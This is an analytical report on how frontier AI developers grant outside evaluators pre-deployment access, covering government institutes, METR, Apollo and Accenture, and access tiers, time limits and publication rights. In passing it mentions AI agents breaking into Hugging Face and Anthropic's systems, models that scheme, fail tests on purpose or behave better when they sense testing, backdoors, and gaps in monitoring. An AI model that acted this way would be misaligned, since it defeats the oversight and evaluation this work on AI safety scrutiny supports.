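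Technical ability cannot fully explain access, because it did not secure access to every later version. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, no organisation outside the United States had access, as AISI's director Henry de Zoete told MPs in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's testing ability is very unlikely to have declined in the preceding five months.

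### The American route

The US AI Safety Institute obtained formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had tested either company's models for them, so a record of such testing cannot have earned the agreements. President Biden's administration established the institute after his 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memorandums of understanding with the two companies, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. They set out a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said she looked forward to beginning technical work with the companies.

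Both companies already had ties to the government. They were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and they joined the institute's consortium on testing guidelines in February 2024. Anthropic had also publicly called for an extra $15 million for NIST, the institute's parent body. According to SC Media, Altman said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark looked forward to a test of the company's next model.

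The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the centre kept testing models for their ability to help with cyber-attacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the centre in charge of national security evaluations. The centre also became the industry's main government contact for testing.

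In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. xAI was not one of the eight companies that had joined the Bletchley testing agreement. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but its count of five omits Meta, which had joined the Bletchley agreement. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but some were of models that were already public, so not all of them involved early access.

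The centre's list of partners makes its political position look more secure than it is. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days in 2026, amid White House concern about his links to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. Hogarth had kept his job in London after selling a stake in the same company. Burns's case suggests that giving up a financial stake was not enough in Washington while the administration was in open dispute with Anthropic. As of May 2026, the centre also had no permanent basis in law.

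By early August that year, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, but it had reversed this policy by 12 October (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Meanwhile, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

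### Which agreements are public

Governments and companies readily announce their agreements but publish much less about the terms. The table shows what their announcements and statements disclose and what they omit.

| Arrangement | What is public | What the public accounts omit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | The governments and companies involved, and the promise to deepen access before release | How much access, and to which models |
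| AISI's arrangements with developers | That voluntary agreements exist, and some of the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have given | A full list of the models under test, and the terms on which a developer may refuse |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Access before and after release, and joint research on risks | How long tests last, and who may publish the results |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Early access, later assessments, and testing in classified environments | How long tests last, and who may publish the results |
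| White House testing framework, August 2026 | That it exists, is voluntary, and covers hacking abilities | The text, which was still unpublished on 10 September |

The last row comes from CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as which weapons questions a model will face, but it is harder to see why the length of a test or the right to publish its results would need to be secret. Unless those terms are public, outsiders can't tell whether an institute has a dependable arrangement or must renegotiate for every model.

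### A signatory without the same access

Canada joined the Bletchley testing agreement, but its experience suggests that joining did not guarantee access. In May 2024 the British and Canadian governments announced a partnership between their institutes, with plans to share expertise and exchange staff. Yet if AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, the Canadian institute did not get access to it.

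One model is limited evidence, and Canada may have had access to others. But Canada had made the same agreement at Bletchley as the UK and had a partnership with AISI, so neither the agreement nor the partnership can explain why Anthropic treated the two countries differently. The UK's early start is a more plausible explanation. By the time the partnership with Canada began, AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers, had published its first results and had tested an unreleased model. This gave it a head start in building relationships with the developers.

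The same explanation does not work for the United States. Its institute has about an eighth of AISI's budget, yet American testers had access to Mythos 5.1 when AISI did not. The obvious difference is that Anthropic is an American company, subject to American export controls and White House pressure. When Narayan announced in October 2026 that AISI would be able to test the latest models, he said he was confident about the arrangement but cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any such outcome will last.

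## Why developers agree, and how much technical credibility explains

OpenAI let METR and Apollo Research test its models for years, and Anthropic put significant engineering work into its early collaboration with METR. No law required either company to do this, so both must have expected something in return.

### What each side gives and gets

The developer commits staff time as well as granting access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company spent several weeks sharing test records and methods with outside reviewers of its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI then explained in writing which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

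The developer also loses some control over its secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried in October 2026 that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

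In return, the developer gets expertise and a second opinion. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI named five outside testers of o3. METR measured how well the model could act on its own and whether it cheated to score well, Apollo looked for scheming, and a company called Pattern Labs tested its hacking ability. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. AISI tested those too, along with chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. Three of the five tested hacking, which suggests that OpenAI wanted its results checked as well as expertise it lacked.

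Outside reviewers can also catch a fault in time to fix it. OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss towards dangerous abilities in order to estimate what a malicious user could turn it into, and changed that training on the reviewers' advice. A weaker test might have made the model look safer than it was.

However skilled a developer's own staff are, they can't make a safety claim that outsiders will believe. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions.

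Developers may also agree because they hope for less regulation, though they are unlikely to say so in an announcement. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord as a signal that the government would not regulate the companies for now. The pledge may have helped them avoid rules, or President Trump may have opposed rules anyway. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes his praise for the executives' "tremendous self-policing", which is consistent with either explanation.

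Evaluators get research material they can't find anywhere else and a track record that helps them get future invitations. Some also get money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

Evaluators contribute their reputation as well as their work. If the public believes an evaluator has checked more than it has, the developer looks safer than it should, and the evaluator shares the blame when something goes wrong. METR wrote its 2024 clarification partly to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up about anything alarming.

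### The credibility explanation and its rivals

The case for credibility starts from that believable safety claim. Approval from an incompetent tester is worthless to a developer, and approval from a tester who never criticises anyone isn't worth much more, because that tester would have approved anyway. A careless tester can also leak secrets. A sensible developer should therefore choose technically credible evaluators, give the most access to those with the best record, and even put up with their criticism.

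Developers describe their choices in roughly these terms. Anthropic lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, and OpenAI says effective assessment takes specialised expertise and rigorous methods. But a developer that chose an evaluator for a less flattering reason would probably say the same, so the actual cases are better evidence than these statements. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

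| Explanation | Why the developer agrees | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Technical credibility | It wants good tests and a claim that others believe | Access grows with an evaluator's record and survives criticism |
| State power | Refusing a government could be costly | Governments get access before they have a record, and politics can take it away |
| Pressure after incidents | It needs to show that it is responding | Access expands soon after a scandal, although evaluators' skills have not changed |
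| Publicity | A respected name makes a release look responsible | Developers advertise the tests and drop evaluators who embarrass them |
| Personal ties | Its staff trust people they already know | Former colleagues get in early, with or without a record |
| Commercial ties | It already does business with the evaluator | Business partners get in ahead of outsiders with more experience |

### When access changed and skill did not

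METR's early history fits the credibility explanation poorly. Its team had early access before it had published much, then little or none during the 2023–2024 gap, when it was publishing its methods. If access had closely followed skill, METR should have had more access in the second period than in the first.

Personal ties explain the early start better than technical credibility does. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI. But those ties did not disappear in the summer of 2023, so they can't explain the gap in METR's access. A reputation takes time to build, and METR's access may have returned because developers had by then seen its methods. That explanation is less convincing because Apollo, which was barely a year old, started working with OpenAI at the same time.

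xAI is a simpler case. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey by saying that it had commissioned no outside test of the model in question. METR and Apollo were both well known by then. In May 2026, xAI signed its agreement with CAISI. A sudden appreciation of good evaluation methods could explain this, but a wish to stay on good terms with Washington seems likelier. CAISI could also offer classified expertise, so its technical value may have counted for something.

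The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations but preferred not to name them. This doesn't fit the publicity explanation, because a developer gains little publicity from unnamed testers. However, the public also can't check that these testers exist.

The largest change came in the autumn of 2026. CNBC wrote that evaluators had occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier. Then Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI. METR and Apollo can't have become much better at their work over one summer, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. NPR also linked the expansion to these incidents.

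Still, the trend towards deeper access began before the incidents. METR's exercise with four companies' internal models ran from 16 February to 16 March, about four months before the Hugging Face break-in. No comparable scandal had happened before the exercise. The incidents appear to have sped up and expanded a kind of access that some developers were already willing to try.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire show how hard it is to separate the effect of pressure from that of credibility. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced OpenAI to make the agreements, and mentions that California sued the company that week. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them.

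The lawsuit came too late to be the cause, since OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts. Mowshowitz is right that no law compelled the company, but it was under a lot of pressure from a chief executive's public promise, an accord signed at the White House and a summer of bad news. That pressure helps explain why OpenAI wanted outside assessors that autumn, but not why it picked these four, whom even Mowshowitz, a critic of the terms, called credible partners. A company needs reputable assessors more when people trust its own assurances less.

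### METR after it criticised Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR still tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and by 15 October Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access. This is good evidence for the credibility explanation. The publicity explanation fits less well, because Anthropic could have stopped inviting METR if it had wanted only flattering publicity.

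It is less decisive than it looks, though. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, and disputed only whether its evidence established that. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the report. The review therefore embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, but didn't delay a launch or make it abandon a product. By October, dropping the best-known evaluator in the field would also have made Anthropic look terrible.

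Keeping access did not give evaluators complete freedom to publish either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Some critics think that METR and Anthropic are too close for their relationship to count as evidence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses to take the companies' money, but that doesn't address concerns about friendship. Its May review is a better response, because it publicly told Anthropic that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator that went easy on its friends would be unlikely to do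 that.

### Why AISI got Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to AISI and no other foreign government body. This fits the credibility explanation fairly well, since AISI has a record of attacking the company's safeguards.

Technical credibility is not the only possible explanation for Anthropic's decision to consult Britain. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and its prime ministers knew Amodei, so a company worried about a dangerous model also had political reasons to go there. Anthropic may never have compared the institutes on merit, and may simply have called the foreign testers it already knew.

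AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 that September helps slightly to distinguish these possibilities. AISI's competence had made it worth inviting, but a decision in Washington could still block its access.

### Accenture and Faculty

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the job includes attacking models to expose flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

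Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group, and Anthropic described plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. They were also launching a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture used Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer. Accenture therefore earns money from persuading other businesses to rely on the models it will examine.

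On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean for embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture plainly does not meet. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

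There are reasonable arguments for choosing Accenture. Anthropic valued its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small research group is unlikely to match. Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, so it may depend less on Anthropic than a start-up would. It can also afford a large staff. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

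None of this explains why Accenture came first. If the choice had depended on a record of testing frontier models, METR would have been the obvious pick, and Anthropic was already talking to METR about taking part with its own funding. Accenture could sign within a week probably in part because of an existing business relationship. METR may also have needed longer because it cared more about the terms. Either way, the order of the announcements is evidence that a developer under pressure does not necessarily start with the evaluator that has the strongest record.

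Commercial ties may explain why Accenture was announced first, but METR got deeper access. By mid-October, Anthropic was developing three levels of access, and METR was using the highest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

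The credibility explanation predicts this, but the relationship Anthropic rewards depends partly on familiarity, which METR had gained through earlier access. A newcomer with equally good methods would have started at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's list also includes an evaluator with a possible commercial tie, Goodfire. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But interpretability is also a rare skill, so OpenAI may have chosen Goodfire for its expertise as well as the commercial tie.

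### How far the cases can settle it

These cases suggest that technical credibility explains who gets deep access better than it explains when developers offer it. The timing seems to depend on pressure and politics. This conclusion is tentative, partly because there are so few evaluators and developers that a single decision at OpenAI can look like a pattern.

Developers also choose who gets access, and the public mostly hears about the evaluators they accept. If a competent group asked for access and received no reply, there may be no record of it, which makes credibility seem to explain more than it does. Criticism can also go unrecorded, because an evaluator might soften a finding for fear of losing access. To outsiders, the evaluator and the developer would then appear to agree.

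Credibility and pressure also tend to rise together. A frightening incident makes evaluators more useful, gives them something important to investigate and brings them press coverage. When their access then grows, nobody can say how much of the growth each factor caused. A better test would be a case where an evaluator with a strong record published a finding that delayed a launch, in a year without such an incident, and then asked to test the next model, but none of the cases here is close to that.

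### Is willingness or capacity scarce?

If developers wanted to admit more evaluators but could not find good ones, credibility would be the main obstacle and training evaluators would be the main remedy. But better evaluators won't solve the problem if developers are reluctant to admit the good ones who already exist.

People at METR and Anthropic have taken different sides on how much technical credibility matters. An Anthropic researcher said the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly solve was the need for one or more widely respected outside organisations that could competently judge a developer's safety case. In a forum discussion some time after METR's clarification of May 2024, a METR staff member wrote that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise.

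The METR employee admitted that the organisation lacked the capacity to promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice. But the employee suggested less demanding forms of scrutiny, such as commenting on a company's safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe. The employee thought it would be misleading to say that Anthropic was eager for more outside oversight but couldn't find anyone useful. METR was even prepared to take the public blame for any evaluation it had no time to run.

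Both sides had an interest in their answer, since each attributed the problem to someone else. Later events support METR's answer for the less demanding forms of scrutiny. OpenAI answered an assurance checklist in 2025, and Anthropic hosted a METR employee for three weeks in 2026. Neither required a breakthrough in the science of evaluation, so the companies could probably have agreed to something similar much earlier.

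The Anthropic researcher had a point about the most demanding work. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss rather than repeat them, because few organizations outside the major companies had the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. NPR found both developers and evaluators willing to admit that the science cannot yet ensure AI systems always behave as people intend.

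The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in ran into both limits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site in total and so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was worse than their own.

Developers' willingness to grant access also affects evaluators' capacity, because an evaluator has little reason to hire specialists for access that a developer may never grant. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its decision to expand would depend partly on whether companies were keen to work with it, whether governments required access, and whom it could hire.

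Money has since become less of a constraint for METR, which says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It still constrains the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

In 2024, willing developers were probably scarcer than experienced outsiders, because developers were turning down help that would have been little trouble to accept. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted outsiders in their offices, and there may no longer have been enough experienced people to meet the demand. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI each had six members.

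## The terms of access: what evaluators may see, for how long, and what they may publish

"Pre-deployment access" can describe both an evaluator that sends a model questions over the internet for five days and one that spends four months reading the model's training records. The two can't draw the same conclusions, and much of the difference comes from the terms they agreed with the developer. Those terms determine which version of the model the evaluator gets, what else it can see, how long it has, who pays, and what it can tell the public afterwards.

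### The model itself

OpenAI has let outside evaluators test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For o3, it also gave them the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Training can add abilities right up to launch, so testing only an early checkpoint can show that a model is already dangerous but not that the released version is safe. Evaluators also need earlier checkpoints if they are to trace a bad tendency in the final model to a particular part of its training.

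A model's safeguards can also change late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and so could not conclude that the protections customers received would work.

A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, may have refused without saying so, or may have failed on purpose, and its final answer can look the same in all three cases. The raw chain of thought can help evaluators tell these cases apart, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Without it, an evaluator can report a low score but has little basis for saying that the score reflects the model's ability. Some doubt remains even with it, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove the answer.

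A safeguards-off version deals with refusals more directly. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and also run separate filters, called classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. An evaluator who gets a model without refusals may therefore still be blocked by the filters. If both protections stay on, the evaluator can't tell how much the model would help somebody who found a way around them, and a dangerous model can look harmless. Testing the safeguards themselves requires a version with all of them on, so a thorough evaluator needs both versions.

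Most outside testing is black-box, meaning the evaluator sends the model text and reads what comes back. This is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing nothing in 1,000 attempts is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. An evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Log-probabilities are the scores from which the model picks each next piece of text. An evaluator who can see them can add them up to calculate how likely a particular answer is, without waiting for the model to produce it. This gives more precise results from fewer attempts, but it only works for answers the evaluator thought to check, and it is less useful for an agent that can reach the same bad result in thousands of ways.

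Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as part of grey-box access, which also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data to bring out hidden abilities. White-box access adds the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would change its output). Without white-box access, an evaluator has very little basis for concluding that a model contains no backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger sets it off. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors because nobody can try every possible trigger.

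Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. Goodfire's interpretability work at OpenAI, announced that November, looks like an exception. Developers have reason to be cautious, because log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients could help a thief reconstruct parts of it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's servers or premises, so that the weights never leave.

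### Documents and staff

Evaluators can answer some questions about a model only by consulting the developer's files. If a model won't answer a question about a pathogen, the reason may be in its system prompt (the standing instructions the developer adds to every conversation). A summary of the training data helps an evaluator guess which dangerous subjects the model has learned. Performance figures for its safety filters show where an attack is most likely to get through.

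An evaluator will also want to know what the developer's own tests found. The least revealing option is an attestation, in which the developer formally confirms or denies something. OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to trust OpenAI's statement. With full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly have reflected its awareness of being tested, and reports and transcripts could also help with that problem.

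Other documents concern the company more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, as much as on the model itself. Even perfect testing of the model might not show whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

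The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had plenty to read. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a September paper with the same lead author as the January one, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They therefore couldn't put the same model back into a similar situation to test their explanation of its behaviour.

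Staff can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for and what people do when the written procedure is inconvenient. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Without interviews, an evaluator can tell that a company has a good policy but will struggle to tell whether the company follows it. Employees may be wrong or have a grudge, so what they say in an interview is often most useful as a lead the evaluator can check.

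### Time and computing power

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, build software to get the best performance from a particular model, or repeat tests that went wrong. They rely on existing tests and software and tend to find only obvious problems, so a short evaluation that finds no problems is especially weak evidence of safety.

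The published periods vary a great deal, partly because the outsiders were doing different work.

| Model | Outsiders | Published period | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | One week | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside evaluators | One week | The model before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and AISI | One week or less | The model before release |
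| ChatGPT Agent | AISI | May to July 2025 | Successive versions of the safeguards against biological misuse |
| GPT-5 | AISI | May to August 2025 | Successive versions of the safeguards against biological misuse |
| gpt-oss | Outside reviewers | Several weeks in 2025 | OpenAI's test methods and records |
| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | The models, and how the companies used and monitored them |

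Charnock and colleagues take the two Claude figures from Anthropic's system cards, though they give the figure for Sonnet 4.5 as "1 week" in one place and "less than a week" in another. Either way, the evaluators had at most a quarter of the time set out in the Code. The longer periods in the table were mostly for reviewing safeguards and documents, which outsiders can study while the model is still changing. METR's exercise in early 2026 ran for about 20 working days, but it covered four companies at once.

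Apart from the delay to the launch, developers can fairly object that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before its release, so a longer test may produce a thorough report on a version that is never released. Evaluators could reduce this problem by starting on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final one, but this would mean more work for both sides.

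Computing power limits an evaluation in a similar way. The 30,000 attempts needed to catch a rare behaviour need little computation if each is a short answer. If each is an hour of work by an agent, they take more than three years of running time, which is practical only with many copies working at once. An evaluator on an ordinary customer's usage limits might have to stop after a few hundred attempts. It could then conclude that a failure is uncommon, but not that the failure is rare enough to ignore when a company runs the agent millions of times.

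### Payment and free use of models

Payment affects an evaluator's credibility more than it affects what the evaluator can learn. If a developer pays, readers can't rule out that the evaluator softened its report to keep the client, even if it didn't.

METR refuses payment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use, so free tokens are worth money. METR accepts them because a large evaluation can use many.

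The free tokens METR receives from developers probably undermine its refusal to take payment a little. But after its fundraising in 2026, METR could presumably afford to buy a good deal of ordinary model use if a developer withdrew its tokens. It could not buy access to an unreleased model at any price. METR therefore depends on developers much more for permission than for tokens, and refusing payment doesn't reduce its need for permission.

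Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, made a similar choice when it agreed to work inside OpenAI for six weeks. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is to be expected, since a developer is unlikely to let outsiders copy its unreleased models onto their own devices.

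### The right to publish

An evaluator that finds something serious can always tell the developer. Its ability to tell anyone else depends on three rights that people often confuse: the right to publish a conclusion, the right to publish the evidence for it, and the right to say that the developer removed something, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency".

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what evidence an evaluator publishes, because it might reveal a trade secret or a way to break a safeguard. If the evaluator can at least say that some evidence was left out, readers can tell a poorly supported conclusion from one whose support they aren't allowed to see.

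In its exercise with four companies, METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The public got less from a pilot at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested the company's system for monitoring its internal agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

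### Three levels and a minimum standard

Evaluators and developers have lacked a common way to describe the terms of access, so a developer that says it gave outsiders access could mean very different things. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box testing, checkpoints, a version without refusals, raw chain of thought, filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on custom data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, full access to the filters |
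| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics (useful for both good and harm), areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Detailed tool configuration and settings | Design of the software around the agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
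| Safeguards | A list, their design and their performance | Nothing | Exact thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a model with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 is for a very large jump in capabilities, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already manage AL2, because existing legal and technical protections would deal with most of the security risk.

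They match the levels to three standards in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code can be interpreted in other ways. Under their reading, AL1, the lowest level, is supposed to describe existing best practice, but it requires 20 business days, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about five.

METR's 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the levels are still useful. METR had much of the access that AL1 requires for the model itself, and the levels make it possible to say exactly what had improved since the week on GPT-4.5.

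The levels do not cover publication, payment or interviews with staff. A developer could therefore offer an evaluator AL3 access but forbid it to publish anything. The public would then learn nothing from the evaluation, even if the developer learned a great deal.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for independent evaluation, sets minimum operating conditions in its 2025 standard, AEF-1, instead of grading access. AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are studying. A study of how politely a model refuses might need only black-box access, while a search for backdoors would need much more. The standard also recommends giving evaluators relevant information about the system prompt, the training, the developer's existing results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as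 well, because otherwise they would be testing a less flexible product than the one on sale.

This is sensible, but people can still disagree about what counts as "enough". A developer may believe that black-box access is enough to test for deception, and an evaluator may disagree. AEF-1 is probably most helpful for making such disagreements visible. Transluce plans to use it in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI.

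### What changes inside the developer's offices

The access levels describe what a developer can hand over. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, where they can also ask to see things that nobody thought to list. If a log contains something odd, they can find the person who wrote the code, which is much harder to do from outside through a formal request.

The first attempts were small, beginning with the single METR employee at Anthropic. In the July and August pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

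Charnock and colleagues' September paper recommends much more access. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give them any further information they asked for or share its specific reason for refusing. They would stay continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body.

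An evaluator on a fixed visit can say that a monitoring system worked in March, but by May the company may have a new model and have rewritten the system. The evaluator would need continuous access, or a return visit, to say whether it still works. Everyone also knows when a fixed visit will happen and can behave well for it. The paper lists unannounced assessments among the options for roughly this reason, though it recommends continuous access.

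### Anthropic's three tiers

Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow work and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, where Anthropic can make limited redactions to its reports and METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

The move from the lowest tier to the middle one may be the most important for readers. If a developer must approve every report before publication, a run of reassuring reports could mean that the models are safe or that the developer withheld the worrying ones. Anthropic's explanation, that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, is a decent reason to check a report for mistakes but a weaker reason to hold a veto.

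METR's right to dispute redactions puts some pressure on Anthropic not to abuse them, because an objection from METR would be embarrassing. But although METR could tell readers about the heavy redactions in its October assessment, they still couldn't examine the missing evidence.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the announcement of 16 November 2026, sets out common protocols for all four agreements, covering secure workspaces, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Each assessor gets access to some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its evaluation needs. ITPro quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

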